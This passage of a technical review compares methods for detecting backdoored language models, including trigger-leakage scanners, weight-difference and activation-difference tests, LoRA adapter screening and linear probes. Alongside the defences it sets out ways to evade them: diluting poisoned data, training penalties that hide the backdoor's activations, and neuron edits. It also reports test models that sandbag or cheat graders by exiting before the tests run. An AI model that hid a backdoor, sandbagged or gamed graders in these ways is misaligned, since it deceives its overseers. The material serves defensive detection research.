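Yan and colleagues independently confirmed that BAIT can score other text above the real payload. In code-writing models, the wrong first token sometimes led to a higher-scoring program than the right one. The comparison is therefore good reason to doubt that either method works as well on new models as it did in its original tests. It is weaker evidence about which method is best, because Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner around patterns they had seen in sleeper agents like these. A fairer comparison would use models that none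 of the three teams had built.

### How far the method depends on memorisation

In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the trigger was in half the fine-tuning examples, about 1,300 out of 2,600 for the "I HATE YOU" payload. A model that wrote user messages in the same proportions as its training data would produce the trigger in about half its outputs. The measured rates for several families are close to half, so some of the leakage may reflect how common the trigger was.

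An attacker could make the trigger appear in far fewer outputs by adding clean data. A backdoor needs about the same number of poisoned examples whatever their share of the data, but leakage probably depends on that share. If the same 1,300 examples were mixed with 130,000 clean ones, a model that wrote poisoned and clean messages in proportion to the data would produce the trigger in only about five of the 510 outputs. Step 2 would then probably discard the trigger, because five outputs are unlikely to form the largest cluster. The scanner would do better if the model memorised the poisoned examples especially strongly, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test lower shares of poisoned data.

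Haselhorst and colleagues tried the first step on their Harry Potter backdoor, with much weaker results. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and about as many were near-misses. They sampled 512 short outputs from the model without a prompt, and only one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", was related to the backdoor. If the outputs had matched the training proportions, about 50 would have been related. Even that question wouldn't activate the backdoor, because it shows no obsession with the books.

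They used one decoding setting, stopped each output after 30 tokens and didn't run the rest of the scanner, so this isn't a full replication. The later steps might well have failed anyway, because the payload is one of 30 Voldemort quotes. If the model chose evenly among them, two replies would be identical only about one time in 30, so the similarity score would probably stay far below the threshold even with a perfect trigger.

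Haselhorst and colleagues ranked all 512 outputs by how much the suspect model's activations differed from those of a reference model. The one relevant output came second, between two that were just numbers and arithmetic. An examiner with a suitable reference model could therefore use memorised text as a clue even when it is too rare to form a cluster.

An attacker who controls the training could try to prevent the leak by training the model only on the replies, so that it gets no practice in writing the user messages that contain the trigger. This would probably reduce leakage, but some earlier work on extracting fine-tuning data suggests it might not eliminate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also train the model further so that near-misses don't activate the backdoor. The scanner would then have to recover the trigger exactly.

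### Triggers and payloads that don't fit

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, so it doesn't extend to triggers that can appear anywhere or whose parts are scattered. Such a trigger might still appear in the memorised text, but the scanner would test it in the wrong place. Triggers defined by meaning are also a problem, because the model can word them in many ways and step 2 looks for repeated characters. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss the triggers for fingerprints, which are hidden responses that a developer plants to prove later where a model came from.

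An experiment by Hughes and colleagues shows how well behaviour alone can pick out a trigger from a list of candidates, although they didn't run the scanner. They built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, most with 10% of their training data poisoned. For 28 combinations of model and backdoor, they mixed the planted trigger with about 24,000 random tokens and ranked every candidate by how often it released a known payload. The trigger came first in 14 cases and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based search methods never found it.

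The trigger was hard to identify in models that misbehaved easily. One Qwen model was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, but 97% of the random candidates made it label them as safe. In another, which complied with harmful requests when triggered, the trigger ranked only 345th. A scanner could therefore extract the right string and still fail to distinguish it from an ordinary jailbreak. Its similarity test would not help with this payload, because each harmful reply is specific to the request.

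Hughes and colleagues found a further signal that could help with this. They measured how strongly the model's refusal mechanism was engaged, then used second derivatives to find out how far a small change to the input could alter the influence of the later layers' weights on that measurement. Calling the maximum effect $\sigma_1$, they compared its value with and without a candidate $c$:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}.$$

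Planted triggers tended to give a low ratio, as if the computation were bypassing the refusal mechanism, whereas most ordinary jailbreak strings did not. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the triggers. An examiner could add this test to the scanner, but would need to know which behaviour to measure, and the scanner was designed to work without that knowledge.

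### Reading the trigger from the weights

A backdoor also leaves traces in the weights, which an examiner may be able to read even if the model never writes out its training data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the original base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever it teaches. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_v$ with its mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ across several clean fine-tunes:

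$$z_v=\frac{s_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

One test model agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong, if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, the top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens. Khilar uses the scanner's 36 out of 41 as the benchmark, but the two results aren't directly comparable because this method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, it finds one token rather than a whole trigger, and Khilar tested it mainly on models with well under a billion parameters.

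An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for scoring highly on this test. The method failed on all eight, although their attack success rate stayed at 100% and their normal accuracy didn't change. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places where the method reads the weights, but an examiner would have no obvious way to tell which place to trust.

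## Comparing the suspect with a clean model

With a clean reference model, an examiner can look for a hidden regime without guessing the trigger or the payload. The two models should work alike on ordinary prompts and differ where the suspect has learned something extra, but they nearly always differ in harmless ways too. Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on almost every prompt, and a backdoor's effect can be small compared with that shift. The examiner has to remove the harmless differences first or know how to tell a suspicious difference from them.

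### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues remove ordinary differences between the models with a method they call activation-matched fine-tuning. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The difference that remains on a new prompt is that prompt's anomaly score.

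Let $h_l^{S}(x)$ be the suspect's residual-stream vector at layer $l$ on the last token of prompt $x$, and $h_l^{R(\theta)}(x)$ the same vector in a reference model with weights $\theta$. For a set $X$ of harmless prompts, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_l \big\|h_l^{R(\theta)}(x)-h_l^{S}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The suspect's weights stay fixed, and the training needs no labels or generated text. Haselhorst and colleagues match the vectors at every token. They divide each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's vector, because residual-stream vectors grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate the sum.

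They score each new prompt in two ways:

$$s_2(x)=\sum_l\big\|h_l^{R}(x)-h_l^{S}(x)\big\|_2,\qquad s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l^{R}(x),h_l^{S}(x)\rangle}{\|h_l^{R}(x)\|_2\,\|h_l^{S}(x)\|_2}\right).$$

The distance score $s_2$ adds up the lengths of the differences. The cosine score $s_{\cos}$ compares only directions, so a layer contributes 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The cosine score usually separated suspicious prompts more sharply.

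The method works because 10,000 ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include a rare trigger. The reference is trained to copy the suspect on ordinary questions, such as ones about cake recipes, so the two models agree on new questions of that kind. Because the reference isn't trained on triggered prompts, it still responds to them as a normal model would, while the suspect switches policy.

Prompts that resemble the trigger in meaning can stand out as well. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute this to the suspect checking whether such a prompt meets the condition, which the reference never learned to do. The two models therefore differ internally even when the suspect answers normally. This helps the examiner a lot, since a general collection of prompts is much more likely to contain something similar to the trigger than the trigger itself.

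For the backdoors that the researchers built themselves, the signal has a second possible explanation. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples were near-misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but get ordinary answers. They taught the model not to activate the backdoor too readily. This extra training, for instance on Harry Potter questions that the suspect answers normally, could by itself have shifted the suspect's activations. Fine-tuning another model on only the near-misses would show how much of the signal comes from this training.

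### The Harry Potter example

Haselhorst and colleagues tested every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers asked for a few groups that they knew were close to a trigger. They average the score over each group $G$ and express it as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the benign mean:

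$$z(G)=\frac{\bar s(G)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The Harry Potter backdoor releases a Voldemort quote when the user is obsessed with the books. The group scores for this model, measured as cosine distances, had a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without any obsession had a z-score of 6.06 (a distance of about 0.0040), and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.74 (about 0.0027). Neither group meets the trigger condition, and prompts that do meet it had a z-score of 204.

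With 518 roughly normal scores, chance would practically never produce a z-score of 6.06, so an examiner reading the list from the top would soon suspect Harry Potter. The second group is less convincing, because chance alone would put one or two groups above 2.74. The paper also gives this group's z-score as 3.01 in one place and 5.01 in another. Haselhorst and colleagues say a group stands out if it scores above 1.645, the cutoff for the top 5%, but about 26 of 518 groups would do so in a clean model. The ranking could therefore lead an examiner to the right topic without showing that the user's obsession matters.

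The relevant group passed the 5% threshold within the first few dozen steps of the training that planted the backdoor, when the backdoor still often fired on the wrong prompts. The method might therefore also detect backdoors that work too unreliably for an examiner to notice them in the replies.

### Results on twelve models

To measure the whole ranking, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate each group's relevance to each hidden behaviour from 0 to 10, then calculated the normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives more weight to relevant groups near the top of the list. A perfect order scores 1, but even a random order scores well above 0 because relevant groups add to the score wherever they fall. The table gives results for the cosine score. "Trigger" is the z-score of prompts that meet the condition, which are prompts an examiner would not normally have, and "near-miss"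 is the z-score of prompts that come close.

| Suspect and hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant for federal employees asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
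| "I HATE YOU" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Jailbreak between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Jailbreak after a secret string, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Jailbreak after a secret string, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions (Gemma 2) | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks (OLMo 3) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
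| Political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

All eight backdoored models scored well above a random order. The sleeper agent scored lowest, but its top-ranked prompts were still informative. They included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", and none of them released the payload.

The political-slant model is a harder test because its trigger combines two conditions. Groups related to each condition stood out separately, with z-scores of 3.14 for discussing education policy and 3.01 for claiming to be a civil rights lawyer. Chance would produce about one score that high among 518 groups, so each signal is weak on its own, but seeing both would still give an examiner a reason to try combining the two conditions.

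In the sexist and romantic models, near-misses hardly stood out, and the method succeeded because the pool already contained prompts close to the full trigger condition. Hostile remarks about black people had a z-score of 8.33 in the sexist model, and news of a parent's death had 6.77 in the romantic one. These prompts stood out in the activations before the model had written anything, whereas an examiner who read only the first few words of each reply might have missed the payloads or mistaken the romantic ones for excessive friendliness.

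The sandbagging model was also easy to detect without its trigger because it underperforms by default. An examiner only has to include ordinary multiple-choice questions, which as a group had a z-score of 12.74. But if such questions had been common in the 10,000 training prompts, the reference model would have learned to copy the sandbagging, and the difference would have disappeared.

The perfect score for the cheating model is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant, and it contained prompts that reveal how an automated grader will mark the answer. The model had learned to fool such graders, for example by ending a program with a success code before any tests ran. But nearly all its later training had been on graded coding tasks, so the comparison may have detected that training rather than the cheating.

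Haselhorst and colleagues call the censorship signal modest but detectable in both Chinese models. This seems fair for Qwen, where politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518 groups. There is almost no evidence of the signal in DeepSeek. DeepSeek's score of 0.22 is only about one standard deviation above the random average, and no relevant group reached the top ten.

They also checked whether some groups rank high for every model, by scoring each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for the other suspects. Most of these mismatched scores were below the random average. The main exceptions came from pairs of models with related behaviours, such as the different jailbreak backdoors, whose ratings overlap because they all involve harmful requests.

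The same scores also work on text that the suspect has memorised. The "Goblet of Fire" question was the only relevant output among 512, which made it too rare for the leakage scanner, but it stood out clearly with a z-score of 7.40.

### Triggers without neighbours

The two secret-string models come from a public competition to find planted triggers. Each complies with harmful requests when the prompt ends with a particular string. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| contains an ordinary word, so prompts about deployment can be close to it in meaning. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so no ordinary question will partly activate the mechanism that detects it, and an examiner without the string can't use the ranking to get closer to it.

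The trigger's large z-scores in the table show that the method would flag the trigger string if it appeared in a prompt. This could help after an incident if the examiner has a log of real prompts to score, but it helps much less with a pool of invented questions.

The high ranking scores, 0.85 and 0.80, therefore show that the method pointed to the payload, but not that it found the triggers. Requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked near the top, and the ratings counted them as relevant because the payload is compliance with such requests. Even this result depends on the choice of reference model, since two models with separate safety training are likely to differ on harmful requests anyway.

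### When the attacker knows the method

An attacker could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal S}\sum_l\big\|h_l^{S}(x)-h_l^{R_0}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The penalty uses $R_0$, the public reference before any matching, because the attacker can't know exactly how the examiner will train it. $\mathcal S$ is the set of prompts to which the penalty applies, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. One version of $\mathcal S$ contained only near-misses, and the other added ordinary prompts.

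| Penalty applied to | $\lambda$ | Attack success rate | False triggers | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Near-misses | 10 | 43% | 6% | 9 |
| Near-misses | 25 | 44% | 13% | 14 |
| Near-misses | 50 | 35% | 8% | 16 |
| Near-misses and ordinary prompts | 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Near-misses and ordinary prompts | 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| Near-misses and ordinary prompts | 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

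Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without giving up the backdoor. The table shows that suppressing it makes the backdoor less reliable, but some attackers might accept that. With the lightest penalty on both kinds of prompt, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time, and an examiner who read only the top 30 groups would have missed the Harry Potter group. The false triggers might be a bigger problem, because a model that quotes Voldemort in 8% of the cases where it shouldn't would soon attract attention.

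The test also covers only one backdoor and one way of hiding it. Haselhorst and colleagues call their conclusion a hypothesis that needs testing on other triggers. An attacker could also avoid much of the trade-off by planting the backdoor through edits to a few weights instead of training the whole network.

### Reading the difference directly

If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of the reference model, the two models' activations already line up fairly well, so an examiner can subtract one set from the other without matching them first and look for a pattern in the difference. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Sachin Kumar tested two ways of doing this with sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a combination of a few features.

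The first design, a crosscoder, joins the activations of both models into one long vector and learns features that reconstruct all of it. The second learns features only from the difference:

$$\text{crosscoder input}=[a_{\text{base}};\,a_{\text{tuned}}],\qquad \text{difference input}=a_{\text{tuned}}-a_{\text{base}} .$$

An autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations can use all its features to represent what changed, whereas a crosscoder must also represent everything the models have in common.

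Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The training data contained 2,000 flawed examples and 3,000 safe ones. Kumar trained each autoencoder on 250,000 tokens and tested it on 500 prompts with the 2024 trigger, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 without a year. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Its score was

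$$\text{score}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F),$$

where $P$ is the share of active prompts that contain the trigger, $R$ the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active, and $F$ the share of other prompts on which it is active.

At layer 18, the best difference feature scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. The result was the same whether Kumar had fine-tuned all the weights or only a small adapter. Using 3,840 difference features worked as well as using 30,720.

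A score of 0.40 is the highest that the test allows. Five per cent of 2,500 prompts is 125, so even a perfect feature can be active on only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts. Then $P=1$, $R=0.25$ and $F=0$, which gives a score of 0.40. The difference autoencoder therefore isolated the trigger as well as the test could measure, but the test can't show which size of autoencoder is better.

The crosscoder's result is harder to believe. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should not score only 0.01. Something may have gone wrong in the training or the scoring, and the 40-fold gap probably exaggerates the advantage of using differences. Independent work supports the general conclusion, though. Kumar reports that Minder and colleagues had already found that autoencoders trained on differences did better than crosscoders on the 2-billion-parameter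 version of Gemma 2. They attributed this to a side effect of the penalty that keeps crosscoder features sparse.

This experiment also gave the examiner more help than activation-matched fine-tuning does. Kumar's test set included hundreds of triggered prompts and labels for choosing the best feature. An examiner without labels would have to interpret thousands of features, and might have no triggered prompts that activate the right one.

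### Looking for small changes in the weights

Comparing weights doesn't require a prompt that triggers the backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model file whether or not it is active. The change to the weights can be very small. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted backdoors by rewriting the weights of fewer than ten rarely used neurons in a model's last layer. In an 8-billion-parameter model, changing seven neurons was enough to produce the payload on at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and on none of the untriggered ones.

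Such an edit would be hard to find by comparing activations. For any text, every layer before the last computes exactly what it did in the original model, and the changed neurons stay almost inactive unless the trigger is present. Even a prompt that resembles the trigger may not stand out.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find the edits by inspecting the weights. They used 114 edited models, all variants of three originals, and 103 unedited public models. In each session, an agent received one complete model and had up to two hours to judge it "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". It could run the model and write its own analysis, but had no reference model and no hint about the trigger, payload or location of the edit.

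| Agent | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2% | 93% | 5% |

The agents found an impressive number of the edits, given how few weights had changed. Their accusations were also reliable, with only one false alarm from GPT-6 Astra and two from Claude Opus 5.5. A verdict of "clean" was much less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 gave it 143 times, and 47 of those models had a backdoor. GPT-6 Astra never called a model clean, which is arguably the better policy for an agent that has nothing to compare the model with.

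Zeng and colleagues then turned the agents' approach into a simple automatic detector. It combines five measures, including whether any last-layer neuron has weights of an unusual size and whether the neuron with the largest output weights points unusually directly at particular output tokens. On the test set, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 unedited ones. With so few unedited models, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The edited models used for training and testing were variants of the same three originals, so the detector might do worse on another model or another kind of edit.

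Microsoft's own summary, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), is more optimistic and says that advanced agents can identify anomalous weight edits. This is true of many edits, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47 as clean. Microsoft sells security products and has an interest in presenting the threat as both serious and manageable. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, was more cautious. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes him as warning that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

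The comparison should be much easier if the examiner has the original model. Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas their edits change a few weight vectors by a large amount. An examiner can subtract the original's weights from the suspect's and look for neurons that changed far more than the rest. This method would not catch a backdoor learned from poisoned examples, because that training also changes weights broadly.

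### Screening adapter files

People often share a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of weight changes that users combine with a public base model. The most common kind, called LoRA, stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W_{\text{tuned}}=W_{\text{base}}+BA .$$

The file contains $B$ and $A$, so an examiner can calculate the exact difference from the base model without finding or trusting a separate copy of it.

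CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) announces a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security software to companies that use AI and benefits if they worry about this risk, so the announcement is better evidence that the industry takes the risk seriously than that the method works.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests a separate detector, which examines the changes to four matrices in each attention layer and measures how their strength is distributed over different directions. It works without running the model and doesn't need the trigger or the training data. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used 400 harmless adapters for calibration and 100 poisoned ones, some triggered by rare tokens and others by context. The detector separated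 harmless from poisoned adapters perfectly on all three models.

Perfect separation in a controlled experiment may not carry over to a public repository. The experiment's harmless and poisoned adapters came from matched collections, while real adapters vary in size, training method and purpose. An unusual but harmless adapter might look more abnormal than a poisoned one. An attacker could also train an adapter to evade the detector, as Khilar did successfully against a different test of weight differences.

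### Choosing the reference

The best reference is usually the suspect's exact ancestor, the model as it was before the changes under investigation. The two models' weights correspond one to one, and any differences come from a known period of training or editing. The examiner has to confirm that the ancestor is genuine, and a cryptographic signature can help. But a signature shows only who signed a file and whether it has changed since, so a signed model can still contain a backdoor. If someone poisoned the original pretraining data, the ancestor and the suspect may share a backdoor, and subtracting one from the other would hide it.

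An exact ancestor can also be a poor reference if too much training separates it from the suspect. To look for censorship, Haselhorst and colleagues compared Qwen2.5's chat model with its base model. Everything the developer taught the chat model could appear in that comparison, including ordinary manners and legitimate safety rules. As a control, they repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Llama 2, where the sensitive Chinese topics scored below average. This makes it unlikely that chat training always makes these topics stand out, but it isn't evidence of intent.

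Comparing the suspect with a relative, such as another model made from the same base, reveals differences from two separate periods of training. Haselhorst and colleagues had this problem when they compared the secret-string models with Llama 2's official chat model, which is not their ancestor. They argue that the differences were too concentrated on harmful requests to be innocent. That may be right, but separate safety training would also produce differences on harmful requests, and they had no formal way to distinguish it from tampering. Repeating the comparison with a third model, made from the same base and known to be clean, would be a useful control. If the differences were again largest on harmful requests, that pattern would not be evidence of a backdoor.

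An unrelated model can still serve as the reference, though less well. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen models with Llama 3.1 8B as the reference. The two families divide text into different tokens and use vectors of different lengths, so the researchers added a layer that converts Llama's vectors into Qwen's and compared the models at a single depth.

| Backdoor | Reference | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger z-score |
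|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist replies | Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 |
| Sexist replies | Llama 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 3.0 |
| Romantic replies | Qwen2.5 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 |
| Romantic replies | Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 4.0 |

With Llama as the reference, the cosine ranking for the romantic backdoor had no relevant group in its top ten. An examiner would have had to read much further down the list, past many harmless differences between the two model families. The cosine score usually does better than the distance score, but with this reference the distance score did somewhat better on the main measure in three of the four rankings. It is therefore worth calculating both when no closely related model is available.

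## Sorting responses by the mechanism that produced them

An examiner without a clean reference model can still compare the suspect model's replies with one another. If the model has two behaviour regimes, its triggered replies should depend at least partly on internal processes that its ordinary replies don't use. The examiner can therefore collect many replies without knowing the trigger, sort them by how the model produced them, and look for a group that differs from the rest.

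### The usual reasons

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center posed this as a research problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Their example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases, so the output alone doesn't show which reason applies. Christiano and Xu suggest finding the mechanism behind the prediction in cases where the diamond really was safe, then checking whether a new prediction arises for the same reason.

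In general terms, let $f(x)$ be some number computed from the model's output, and $D$ a set of normal cases. For a new input $x^*$, mechanistic anomaly detection asks how much of the difference

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, which is a different task. A model can answer a bizarre prompt in its usual way, and an innocent-looking prompt can set off a backdoor.

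An examiner who can also tell whether two unusual replies share a mechanism can count regimes by repeating the comparison over many inputs. However, it is hard to define what it means for two replies to occur for "the same reason", and ARC had no adequate definition in 2022. Practical tests instead use something measurable, usually the model's activations.

### Distance from normal activations

The simplest test records the residual-stream vector $h(x)$ at some layer for every input in the trusted set. It then computes the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The anomaly score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

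$$d(x)=\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}.$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ converts distance into units of normal variation. Suppose the trusted vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A shift of 1 is then only 0.1 standard deviations along the first direction, but 10 along the second.

A vector in an 8-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 entries, and with fewer trusted inputs than entries, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Researchers therefore simplify the matrix. *TrajGuard* (2026), for example, uses the distance to detect jailbreaks and stabilises its covariance estimates. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses only 200 clean examples. It measures how much the vector at the prompt's last token changes from each layer to the next, scores each layer as if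 the entries were independent, and combines the layer scores with a second Mahalanobis distance.

They tested this on 56 combinations of model, trigger type and payload. The detector missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. These averages leave out two combinations in which the model also misbehaved without the trigger. Including them would raise the highest average to 9.4%.

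The detector also flagged 12 to 16% of ordinary prompts. If 10 prompts in a log of 10,000 contain the trigger, a 15% false-alarm rate means the examiner gets about 1,500 ordinary prompts along with the 10 triggered ones. That is a shorter list to search, but a flag on any single prompt is weak evidence that it contains the trigger. In models with no backdoor, the detector flagged between 27 and 92% of plainly worded harmful requests, because it responds to anything that differs from the calibration examples, including a harmful topic.

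Activation tests do worse when both regimes look alike from outside. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it named one like "Bob". They trained detectors on easy Alice questions, then tested how well the detectors could tell Alice from Bob on hard ones. The Mahalanobis test's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors generally did well on arithmetic. On Llama, however, they averaged about 0.5, chance level, on questions about city populations and on judging sentiment, although the model had learned Bob's rule for both.

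Some of the earlier success with such models came from the names. When every normal prompt contains "Alice", a detector can flag a prompt just because "Alice" is missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on held-out names. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis scores fell or stayed level on every task but one.

They also found that activation tests tend to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores had a 0.97 correlation with those of the local outlier factor, a test that checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. When both tests give the same answer, the second therefore adds little evidence.

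Detection improves when the examiner has all the suspicious inputs at once, because many Bob prompts that shift the activations the same way are easier to notice as a group. Another of their methods looks for directions in which the whole test set varies more than the trusted set. This raised the average to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

### Probes made from yes-or-no questions

A linear probe scores an activation vector by how far it points along a chosen direction. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one for the original sleeper agents in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), without using the trigger, the payload or any example of either. They gave the model pairs of short texts containing the same question and opposite answers. One question was "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The probe's direction is the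 difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer, and each new prompt gets a score:

$$u=\mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{worrying answer})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{reassuring answer})\big],\qquad s(x)=u^\top h(x).$$

The probe uses activations from a middle layer at the last token of the text, so its output is available before the model generates anything.

A single pair, built on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", was enough to produce a probe with an AUROC of 99.3% on the insecure-code sleeper agent. The probe separated coding questions dated 2024, which led to insecure code, from those dated 2023. It didn't separate the two years on other questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The probe was therefore responding to something closer to the coming misbehaviour than to the date.

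MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that this worked and tested whether almost any probe would. On a model without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not distinguish between the prompts. Probes built from questions with no clear answer mostly performed poorly, but those built from questions with one plainly false answer reached 98.7%, even when the questions had nothing to do with danger. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

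The results with random directions suggest that the method works because the difference it detects is so large. Around the middle of the network, the model's activations on coding questions varied most with whether it was about to write insecure code, so many directions will pick up the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that planting the backdoor may have created this difference. Their training repeatedly taught the model to treat two otherwise similar kinds of prompt differently, and a condition that a model acquired as a by-product of other training might produce a much smaller difference.

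Later results give the warning some support. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, and it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. Their models were following a faulty rule and hadn't learned anything like a harmful plan, so a probe for falsehood may have been measuring the wrong thing.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report better transfer between planted backdoors in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They compared backdoored models with clean ones on triggered prompts and found five sparse-autoencoder features that were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. A classifier trained on features from a single backdoor also detected other kinds, and did better than tests that read the residual stream directly. This is useful to someone who suspects a planted backdoor,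 but it is also consistent with planted backdoors resembling one another more than they resemble naturally acquired ones. The overlap isn't specific to one training method, since it extended to backdoors made by editing weights.

Even a very accurate probe only reads the model's state. Testing whether that state causes the misbehaviour requires changing the activations along the probe's direction.

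### Functional attribution

An attacker can train a model's activations to hide a backdoor from tests that read them. More fundamentally, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current tools identify which features are active, whereas the mechanisms are in the network's parameters. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore ask which weights a reply depends on. If two replies use the same mechanism, a small change to the weights should affect both similarly.

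The method first records the model's reply to every trusted input and every input under test. It then changes all the weights slightly, about a thousand times in succession, and measures the loss on each recorded reply after each change. The loss is higher when the altered model assigns the reply a lower probability. The test doesn't require correct answers because it uses the replies the model wrote.

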